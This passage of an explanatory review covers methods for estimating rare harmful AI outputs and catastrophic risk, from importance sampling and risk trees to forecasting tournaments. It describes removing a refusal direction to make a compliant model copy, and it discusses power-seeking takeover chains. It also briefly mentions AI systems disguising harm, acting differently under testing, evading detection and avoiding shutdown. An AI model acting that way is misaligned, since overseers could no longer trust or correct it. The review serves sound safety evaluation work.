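For example, suppose the worst case among 100 queries is 10^−6 and the worst case among 1,000 is 10^−4. With natural logarithms, the scores are −2.63 and −2.22, a rise of 0.41. Adding 0.41 for each further tenfold increase in queries gives the last two rows of this table.

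| Queries | Score | Worst elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 10^−6 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 10^−4 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 10^−2.67, or about 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 10^−1.78, or about 1.7% |

Each step multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from 6 to 4 to 2.67 to 1.78.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, which gives a straight line for the most extreme scores. They have some reasons for this choice, but a small test may not include queries extreme enough for the line to apply.

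The forecast depends on a line fit to only the ten highest scores, so a few unusual queries can change it a lot. If the worst case in 1,000 queries had been 10^−5 instead of 10^−4, the forecast for 10,000 queries would be about 30 times lower, at about 1 in 15,000.

The researchers tested the method by having a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of the tests measured the probability that a model would answer with one particular sentence containing dangerous information, because this can be calculated from the token scores without generating any answers. For two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base models, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

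The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

About 34% of the forecasts were too low. This error is more dangerous than forecasting too high, because it leads developers to think a system is safer than it is. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

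In a smaller test that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of whether any query would produce a key term in more than half of its answers were right in 75% of cases. They also forecast how often different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead the model to choose power-seeking and similar answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the worst case was 5 percentage points.

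A deployment can be risky even if no single query is. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this kind of total risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In all of these tests, the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. The tests therefore didn't cover changes in the kind of query, such as those real attackers make as they adapt to the model.

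### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Measuring elicitation probabilities by drawing thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show why a few answers per query are not enough. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around refusals.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always takes the top token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random ones |
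|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

They solve this by importance sampling from an unsafe copy of the model. To make the copy, they find a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and controls refusals, then partly remove it, so the copy complies with harmful requests much more often. They draw answers from the copy and weight each one by the original model's probability of writing that answer, divided by the copy's. For instance, if the copy writes a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and the original would write it once in 10 million, each occurrence in the sample counts as 1/10,000 of a failure.

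A copy that is too different from the original will mostly write answers that the original almost never would. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the token probabilities of the two models, or let the copy begin each answer and the original finish it. They choose the settings they expect to give the most accurate estimates.

The method's results matched those of ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, while ordinary sampling with the same number would find no failures 95% of the time. Some of its estimates were far lower, including one of 5 in 10^12. The comparison with ordinary sampling can't confirm those, because it used 10,000 ordinary answers per request and left out requests that produced no harmful ones.

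Angell and colleagues also reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the new versions more likely to get a harmful answer. Small changes in wording could still greatly raise the risk. One question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, but its most effective rewording had a 19% chance. An estimate for one query therefore reveals little about the risk when someone words the same request differently. Measuring many versions helps, since estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well.

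Long answers make importance sampling harder because an answer's weight is a product over all its tokens. If the copy's probability is 10% higher than the original's for each of 100 tokens, the copy is about 14,000 times (1.1^100) as likely to write that answer. Another harmful answer might become only ten times as likely. The few answers with large weights, like the second one, then dominate the estimate.

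Yang and colleagues address this by training the copy towards the rare event, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty grows when a few answers start to dominate. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, their method needs no examples of the rare event, but it needs a training signal that shows when the copy is getting closer to it.

They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could check independently, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For events that depend on which tokens appear, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. Once they had trained a copy of GPT-2 Small, 128 answers were usually enough to come within a factor of about 16 of the true probability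 in 95% of repeated attempts. This is impressive for such rare events, though the use of a particular token is much easier to define than a dangerous plan.

### Extrapolating from an unsafe copy

Pernice and Aranguri instead blend the token scores of the original model and an unsafe copy, and measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request. They find that, at least when this rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as the original's share increases. If the blend complies 10% of the time when it is 40% original and 1% of the time when it is 60% original, extending the line gives 0.1% at 80% original and 0.01% for the original itself.

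They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using requests the model had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to pick out the requests it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. However, their version of importance sampling drew answers directly from the unsafe copy, without the mixing that Angell and colleagues found useful.

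The test also measured only how well the estimates separated riskier requests from safer ones, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too low would have got the same result. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that they observed the straight line in the cases they tried and that it may not hold elsewhere.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a failure happens when some score passes a high threshold. Start with 1,000 random points and find the level that the top 100 exceed. Discard the rest, copy the top 100 until there are 1,000 points again, and nudge each copy at random without letting it fall below the level. Then find the level that the top 100 of these new points exceed, and so on. If it takes six rounds to reach the threshold, the estimated probability of a failure is:

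0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in a million

Each factor of 0.1 is the conditional probability of reaching the next level from the current one. The method needs thousands of points and many nudges, but not millions of random samples.

Text is hard to change in small steps because replacing one word can have a large effect. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore applies the method to activations. The score is the gap between the unwanted token and the strongest alternative. Parulekar and Liu fit a distribution to the activations from real inputs and draw their points from it. If the fitted distribution is wrong for extreme values, the estimate will be wrong too. The method may also reach activations that no actual text could produce.

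They compared multilevel splitting with Wu and Hilton's methods on the same small models. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no failures and so gave an estimate of exactly zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest outputs. The estimates from multilevel splitting were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and a few were far too low.

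### When underestimates cost more

Researchers need a score to compare such methods, and the choice of score can change which method wins. Parulekar and Liu propose an adjustable one. If q is the true probability and p is the estimate, the penalty is:

q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, with t running from q to p

The number α determines how the penalty treats errors in each direction. At α = 1.5, an estimate that is ten times too low costs about the same as one that is ten times too high. Above 1.5, underestimates cost more. The tiny number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives the main score that Wu and Hilton used. These are the penalties when the true probability is 1 in a million:

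| Estimate | Squared error of the logarithm | Wu and Hilton's score | Adjustable score, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 5.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Ten times too low | 5.3 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Zero | Infinite | Infinite | About 1,100 |

Suppose one method's estimates are always ten times too high, while another's are five times too high half the time and five times too low the other half. On the adjustable score with α = 1.5, the second method does better, with an average penalty of 1.4 compared with 3.0 for the first. On Wu and Hilton's score it does worse, with 1.6 compared with 1.4, because that score penalizes its underestimates so heavily.

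If we knew that a method's estimates were always ten times too high, we could divide them by ten. But finding this out requires comparing the estimates with known probabilities, which are hard to obtain when failures are very rare.

The same reversal appeared in Parulekar and Liu's tests. When errors in both directions counted about equally, multilevel splitting beat recombined activations on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombined activations did better because they mostly overestimated. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer a method that errs on the high side, while someone who would waste a lot of effort on false alarms may prefer the less biased one.

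The comparison is least certain for the rarest outputs. An output with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the "true" value has a standard error of about 48%.

### What the number covers

Each of these estimates is for a particular behaviour, which someone has to define in a way that a computer can check. For example, the sentence test that Jones and colleagues used would miss the same dangerous information if it were worded differently. Angell and colleagues used another model as a judge, which can detect many kinds of harmful answer but also makes mistakes.

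When failures are very rare, even an accurate judge can distort the estimate. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers. The judge will flag about 101 answers in a million, and only one of them will be harmful. Even a perfect estimate of how often the judge flags an answer would then be about 100 times the true failure rate. The judge could also miss harmful behaviour that a capable system had disguised.

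The estimate also applies only to the inputs that the researchers specified. Even a perfect measurement of how often an agent working alone attacks an outside company would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, in which agents influenced one another. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their method to conversations of more than one turn and to models that reason before answering, but they leave both to future work. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a guarantee of safety.

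Finally, these methods measure what a model does, not the harm that follows. Suppose a developer correctly estimates that a model gives usable instructions for a weapon in 1 in a billion answers, and the model gives a billion answers a day. The developer should expect about one such answer a day. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, the developer would also need probabilities that examining the model can't provide: how likely the recipient is to want to use the instructions, be able to get the materials, have the skill to follow the instructions and avoid being caught.

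## Does breaking a catastrophe into steps give a better estimate?

To estimate the chance that a model's dangerous answer leads to a catastrophe, analysts often estimate the probability of each step separately and multiply the results. This lets them use different evidence for different steps, and it can show which step matters most. But the result can be badly wrong if the steps are related or if the analysts leave out another route to the same harm.

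### Fault trees and event trees

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident from the chances of the smaller failures that could lead to one. According to Jackson and colleagues, the study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees for this purpose. Critics disputed how precise its figures were, but the aerospace and chemical industries developed the methods further.

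A fault tree starts with the harm and works backward. The analyst asks what could directly cause the harm, then what could cause each of those, and stops at events whose chances someone can estimate. An AND gate joins causes that must all happen, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone.

For example, let the harm be that a terrorist gets usable instructions for a weapon from an AI model this year. One route is to get past all three safeguards on a commercial model, which is an AND gate. Another is to download an open-weight model that has the same knowledge. An OR gate joins the two routes. If they are independent and have chances of 1% and 5%, the chance of the harm is:

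1 − (0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 6%

Perfect safeguards on the commercial model would lower this only to 5%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point without numbers. Blocking a step reduces the risk from the routes that need it, but we know little about the overall risk until someone has examined the other routes.

An event tree starts with the first fault and works forward. In a reactor, the first fault might be a broken pipe that leaks coolant. The analyst then asks whether the emergency cooling starts, whether the operators respond correctly, and so on. Each answer creates a new branch. Analysts often combine the two methods by using a fault tree to estimate the chance of each branch.

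The three safeguards make a simple event tree. Out of a million attempts at misuse, the model refuses 990,000, the filter stops 9,900 of the remaining 10,000, and account monitoring stops 99 of the last 100, so one attempt gets through.

However, this calculation assumes that the filter stops 99% of the 10,000 attempts that reach it, and these may be unusual. If the model complied because attackers had disguised their requests, the filter might miss many of those requests for the same reason. If it stopped only half, 5,000 attempts would reach the monitoring, and about 50 would get through.

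### A cause that all the safeguards share

Nuclear engineers allow for this with a simple method called the beta-factor model. They divide each component's failures into those with a separate cause and those whose cause disables all the components at once. For the safeguards, a shared cause might be an attacker who steals an administrator's password and switches them all off.

Each safeguard fails in 1 of 100 attempts. If 10% of those failures come from the shared cause, it occurs in 1 of 1,000 attempts, and all three safeguards fail every time. The other failures happen separately, at a rate of 0.9% for each safeguard. The chance that all three fail is therefore about:

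0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009) = 0.0010007

This is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the estimate that assumes independence.

| Share of each safeguard's failures that come from the shared cause | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Even if only one failure in a thousand has a shared cause, the joint failure rate is 11 times the independent estimate. Protecting the administrator's password would reduce the risk far more than adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness, which would leave the chance of all four failing at about 1 in 1,000.

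Testing the safeguards in pairs could reveal the problem. If a shared cause accounts for 10% of each safeguard's failures, any two would fail together about 11 times in 10,000 attempts, compared with once if they were independent. But the safeguards will still look independent if the tests leave out the shared cause, for example because no tester tries to steal a password.

### Carlsmith's six steps

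The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first made public in 2021. He estimated the chance that AI systems pursuing power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future, which could happen without everyone dying. He divided the route to such a catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

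| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their own situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
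| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he revised it to more than 10%. Modest changes to the individual steps can double the total, such as raising each of the first five figures by about 15%, so that 40% becomes 46% and 80% becomes 92%.

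The steps make disagreements easier to locate. Someone who thinks 5% is far too high has to say which figures are wrong, and two people who both say 5% may disagree about almost every step. The table also gives estimates for smaller harms at intermediate steps, such as a 14% chance that power-seeking AI causes more than $1 trillion of damage.

### Do long chains make the result too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has called a common misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate-sounding probability. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and twenty give about 1%. In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which produced an estimate of 2%, and Trump won.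 One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher.

The same thing can happen with AI. Imagine that a takeover requires three steps, and that each succeeds 80% of the time if AI systems turn out to be very capable and 20% of the time if they don't. If the two cases are equally likely, each step has a 50% chance on its own. Multiplying gives 12.5%, but the correct figure is the average of the two cases:

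(0.8³ + 0.2³) / 2 = 26%

An analyst can get the right answer from a chain by using conditional probabilities. Success at the first step is evidence that the systems are very capable, which raises the chance of the second step to 68%. Success at both raises the chance of the third to about 76%. Multiplying 50%, 68% and 76% gives 26%.

Carlsmith's estimates are already conditional, so the objection applies to him only if he didn't adjust them enough. His fifth estimate, 40%, assumes that AI systems have already done over $1 trillion of damage. Damage on that scale suggests that people are bad at controlling these systems, which makes a complete loss of power more likely. But it would also alarm governments and might lead them to act. Whether 40% is too low depends on which effect is stronger, and we can't work that out by multiplying the probabilities.

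The last steps in a chain can also be related. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that for AI to cause human extinction, people must fail both to stop the disaster and to preserve or restore what they need to survive. Both tasks may require the same institutions and infrastructure, so people may be less able to recover from a disaster they can't stop.

The other objection is that a chain covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's third step is that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones. But a careless developer might deploy a dangerous system even if safe ones were easy to build, and the chain's estimate leaves out this possibility.

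An analyst can repair this by adding a branch. Carlsmith's figures imply a 60% chance that the third step is false, given the first two. Suppose there is then a 10% chance that some systems still seek power and cause the same damage, and that the last two steps have the same chances as before. The new branch adds:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 1.2%

The total rises from 5.1% to 6.3%. Deliberate misuse of AI would need further branches, because Carlsmith's question doesn't cover it.

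So neither objection shows that breaking an event into steps must give a low answer. Adding branches can also bias an estimate upward. If someone lists 30 independent routes to catastrophe and gives each at least a 1% chance, their estimate that at least one will happen must be at least 26%, however unlikely the routes really are.

### Adapting the method to AI systems

The approach that grew out of studies like the one in 1975 is called probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why engineers can't apply it to AI unchanged. To assess a power grid, they can diagram its generators, transformers and circuit breakers and combine the known failure rates of these parts. A neural network has no comparable parts. Developers also keep changing it, and it may develop ways of failing that its designers never considered.

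Wisakanto and colleagues therefore replace the list of parts with a list of the system's "aspects". These include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, what its surroundings let it do (such as use the internet), and the areas of life where harm could occur. Assessors take one aspect at a time and ask what would become possible if it were as strong as it could plausibly be while everything else stayed the same. They also ask how the system could cause harm by succeeding at something dangerous, as well as by failing at something useful.

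They then trace routes from the system to the harm and from the harm back to the system, much as event trees and fault trees do. They record their assumptions along the way and put the results in a report card.

The framework uses wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. This is more honest when there are no failure statistics, but the bands get wider when multiplied. If each of three steps has a conditional probability between 1% and 10%, the chance of all three is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000.

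Wisakanto and colleagues cover many hazards in less detail, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible for deciding what to investigate, but less helpful for deciding whether a risk is below some limit, because the limit may fall inside the estimated range.

### A cyberattack model from inputs to output

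A more detailed approach is to model a few scenarios with numbers. Malcolm Murray and others at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a method for this in 2025. A companion paper led by Steve Barrett applied it to cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues describe how the method works.

The modellers first choose scenarios that differ in attacker, target and method. They break each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. They use historical data as a baseline, then ask experts how much an AI model with a given score on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, would change each input. They also experiment with using language models as the experts.

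AI can affect four kinds of input: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Input | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 50 | 60 |
| Attacks per group per year | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of breaking in | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of then spreading through the network | 50% | 60% |
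| Chance of then locking the files before anyone notices | 50% | 60% |
| Average damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2.2 million |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 27 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $59 million |

No input rises by more than 25%, but the expected damage almost triples. This is a good reason to model the whole chain, since someone who looked at each change separately might think none of them mattered much.

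The experts are unsure of every input, so the modellers replace each number with a distribution. For probabilities they use Beta distributions, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each input, calculates the annual damage, and repeats this many times. The output is a range for the expected annual damage, such as the interval that contains 90% of the results.

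The range is only right if the computer draws related inputs together. In the takeover example, each of the three steps had either a 20% or an 80% chance of success. If the computer draws these values separately, all three are high in one run out of eight, but if they depend on the same underlying ability, all three are high in half of the runs. Separate draws therefore make the worst results look much too rare.

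Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models assume that their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* makes a similar criticism of published attempts to quantify AI risk.

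Part of the difficulty is the number of possible relationships between inputs. Five inputs form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Someone has to estimate how strongly the inputs in each pair are related, and those estimates may be so uncertain that including them doesn't improve the model. Jackson and colleagues regard this as a strong practical reason to use few inputs.

### Putting the dependence into the model

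A Bayesian network can represent many of these relationships with a single node. The modeller adds a node for the AI model's general hacking ability and draws an arrow from it to each step of the attack. The steps then tend to succeed or fail together, and the modeller doesn't have to estimate the relationship between every pair.

With the network, testing one step can also change the estimate for another. With the figures from the takeover example, seeing an AI model succeed at the first step would raise the chance of the second from 50% to 68%. A simulation that treated the steps as independent would leave it at 50%.

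*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using networks of this kind to estimate whether a threat has crossed a preset limit, such as one that would require a developer to pause deployment. The networks include defences as nodes, so analysts can estimate how much a new defence would reduce the risk.

Arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, so the network can't directly show how attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. A modeller can represent this by making a new copy of the nodes for each week or month, but every copy needs more probabilities. The scenario models have a similar weakness, because most describe one likely attack against a fixed defence.

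### How could anyone check such a model?

Jackson and colleagues discussed these methods with 22 experts at a workshop and published the results in September 2026. Their team includes developers of the scenario models and of the Bayesian networks, which makes their criticism of both more convincing.

The main unsolved problem is how to test the models. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have never happened, and there are few good records of near misses. A few years without a catastrophe don't help much, because they are consistent with a wide range of annual risks.

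The evidence used in the risk models has problems too. Test scores show whether an AI model can do something, but not how often criminals will use it that way or how much harm will follow. AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Incident reports often leave out which tools the attackers used, and their estimates of damage vary widely.

Even the baseline for estimating how much AI adds to cybercrime, which is the damage attackers would do without it, is becoming harder to measure. As more attackers use AI in ways that outsiders can't see, analysts will have fewer attacks made without AI to use as a comparison. Jackson and colleagues suggest that recruiting people and giving AI to some of them may eventually be the only way to measure the difference.

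Experiments can check parts of a risk model. For instance, a model might assume that AI doubles a beginner's chance of breaking into a network. Researchers could test that assumption by giving beginners a hacking task, with and without AI, and comparing their success rates. The results could show that one of the model's inputs was badly wrong, but they would not validate its estimate of total damage.

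Analysts can also change each input and see how much the result changes. In the safeguards example with a 10% shared cause, halving the rate of the shared cause halves the joint failure rate, while halving the rate of separate failures barely changes it. A developer can use this test to decide which number to investigate, but it would not help an analyst who had left the shared cause out of the model.

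Another proposal from the workshop is to build several models and compare them. Two models might give different estimates of the annual damage but the same ranking of two safety measures by effectiveness, which could be enough to choose between the measures. But this agreement is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same experts or leave out the same dependence.

The participants did not agree on how often to update the models, but they mostly agreed that important news, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, should trigger an unscheduled update. They also found no objective way to decide when a set of scenarios is complete enough. Jackson and colleagues note that many current methods may therefore give something closer to a lower limit on the risk. Such an estimate can still help compare safety measures, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

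### Scenarios that nobody has listed

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce the number of missing scenarios. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined yet. People often assume that the worst event they know of is the worst that can happen, which Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Carpenter and colleagues want to imagine events in the third group before they happen.

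They modeled this on terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never occurred. A 2024 request described a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and gave the street corner, time of day and wind direction. Insurers had to estimate property damage, the cost of closed businesses and injured workers' claims.

Dark speculation would turn this into a regular process for AI. One group writes a detailed scenario. A separate group of underwriters, who are experienced in pricing risks, estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The organisers combine these figures with evidence from real events, publish the scenario and the updated estimate, and start again with a new scenario.

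Separating the writers from the underwriters is central to the proposal. Writers have to make a disaster believable, and working out how it could happen may lead them to overestimate its chances. Underwriters who did not write the scenario can more easily judge it very unlikely. The process is meant to correct exaggerated fears as well as find neglected risks.

For example, suppose the underwriters have priced three scenarios.

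| Scenario | Frequency | Damage | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Once in 100 years | $10 billion | $100 million |
| B | Once in 1,000 years | $200 billion | $200 million |
| C | Once in 10,000 years | $1 trillion | $100 million |

The total is $400 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who relies on past events and has only some chance of thinking of each scenario unaided. If that chance is 25%, the analyst will on average miss 75% of the total, or $300 million a year.

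This comparison treats the underwriters' estimates as the standard. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the damage estimates, but assume they average out to zero. Errors in the frequency estimates can matter just as much. If scenario C really happens once in 1,000 years, its expected damage is $1 billion a year and the total is $1.3 billion.

The insurance example supports only half of the process. In it, insurers mainly estimate what a given attack would cost, and they know which buildings and workers they cover. They have no similar records for estimating how often such an attack will happen. To show that underwriters can correct exaggerated fears, Carpenter and colleagues also assume that underwriters estimate frequency more accurately for larger disasters. That may be true of experienced underwriters, but nobody has shown it for AI catastrophes.

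Specifying a street corner and a wind direction makes the damage from an attack easier to estimate, but the chance of an attack at exactly that place and time is close to zero. So the underwriters have to estimate the chance of a whole class of similar attacks, and decide how broad that class is. If two classes overlap, adding their expected damage counts some attacks twice.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Writers tend to imagine events like those they already know. The basic mathematical model leaves out the possibility that one disaster triggers another. Terrorists could learn from published scenarios, and an AI system trying to avoid detection might choose a harmful action that nobody had described. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, although that would make them harder for others to check.

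Above all, the process can't put a probability on events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues leave such events out of the comparison because every analyst misses them. They also warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the remaining risk.

Two teams working separately could roughly estimate how many scenarios they have both missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. If one team lists 20 scenarios, the other lists 25, and 10 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If the teams work independently and every scenario is equally easy to find, the second team has probably found about half of all the scenarios such teams could find. Its 25 scenarios then imply a total of about 50. The two teams have found 35 of these, so about 15 are missing. But teams that read the same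 papers will have more scenarios in common, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any scenario that neither team could have thought of.

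## How good are people at judging very small probabilities?

Most of the methods described so far rely on someone to estimate a number that nobody can measure. Underwriters estimate how often an imagined disaster would happen, and modellers ask experts for the probabilities in a Bayesian network. The largest test of such judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

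### The tournament of 2022

The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and related subjects. Over four stages, they refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams, and they could win money for persuading others.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted the other superforecasters' and experts' forecasts, and scored well if those predictions were close. If the superforecasters' typical forecast was 0.4%, a participant who had predicted it would be 0.5% would score better than one who had predicted 5%.

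Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these median forecasts. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that AI reduces the population below 5,000.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
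| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but for extinction by 2100 it is only about eight times as high. In 2026, the Institute asked four AI models for forecasts of catastrophe. Their figures were close to the experts', but the models may have learned from published forecasts like these.

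The experts and superforecasters may differ in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated preventing human extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

### Four months of argument

According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, 2023), the two sides disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start on the questions that had divided them most, such as extinction from AI. The organisers had expected discussion to bring them together.

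Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if people were weighing evidence as Bayesians should, but less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, with little risk that events would soon embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were about long-range AI risk.

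The format may also have been part of the problem. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and often waiting more than a week for feedback. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complex topics.

A follow-up project gave people with opposing views a better chance to agree. Its 22 participants, some very worried about AI and some sceptical, each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the project in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The worried group started with a forecast of about 25% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with about 0.1%. The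 Institute gives the two groups' forecasts as 20% and 0.12%, which are still more than a hundredfold apart.

Karger thinks the participants understood each other's arguments well. They also looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might settle their disagreement. Answering the best of these is expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

For example, the sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body such as METR concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But they gave such a finding only a 1% chance. Since their estimate today should equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by probability, the absence of such a finding should lower it only to about 0.09%. The sceptics therefore expected to learn almost nothing from the question, even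 though a positive answer would have raised their estimate tenfold.

The groups were much closer on what would happen eventually. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about how soon the harm would come.

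### Did events favour either side?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results AI systems later achieved on three standard tests and in a mathematics competition.

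| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

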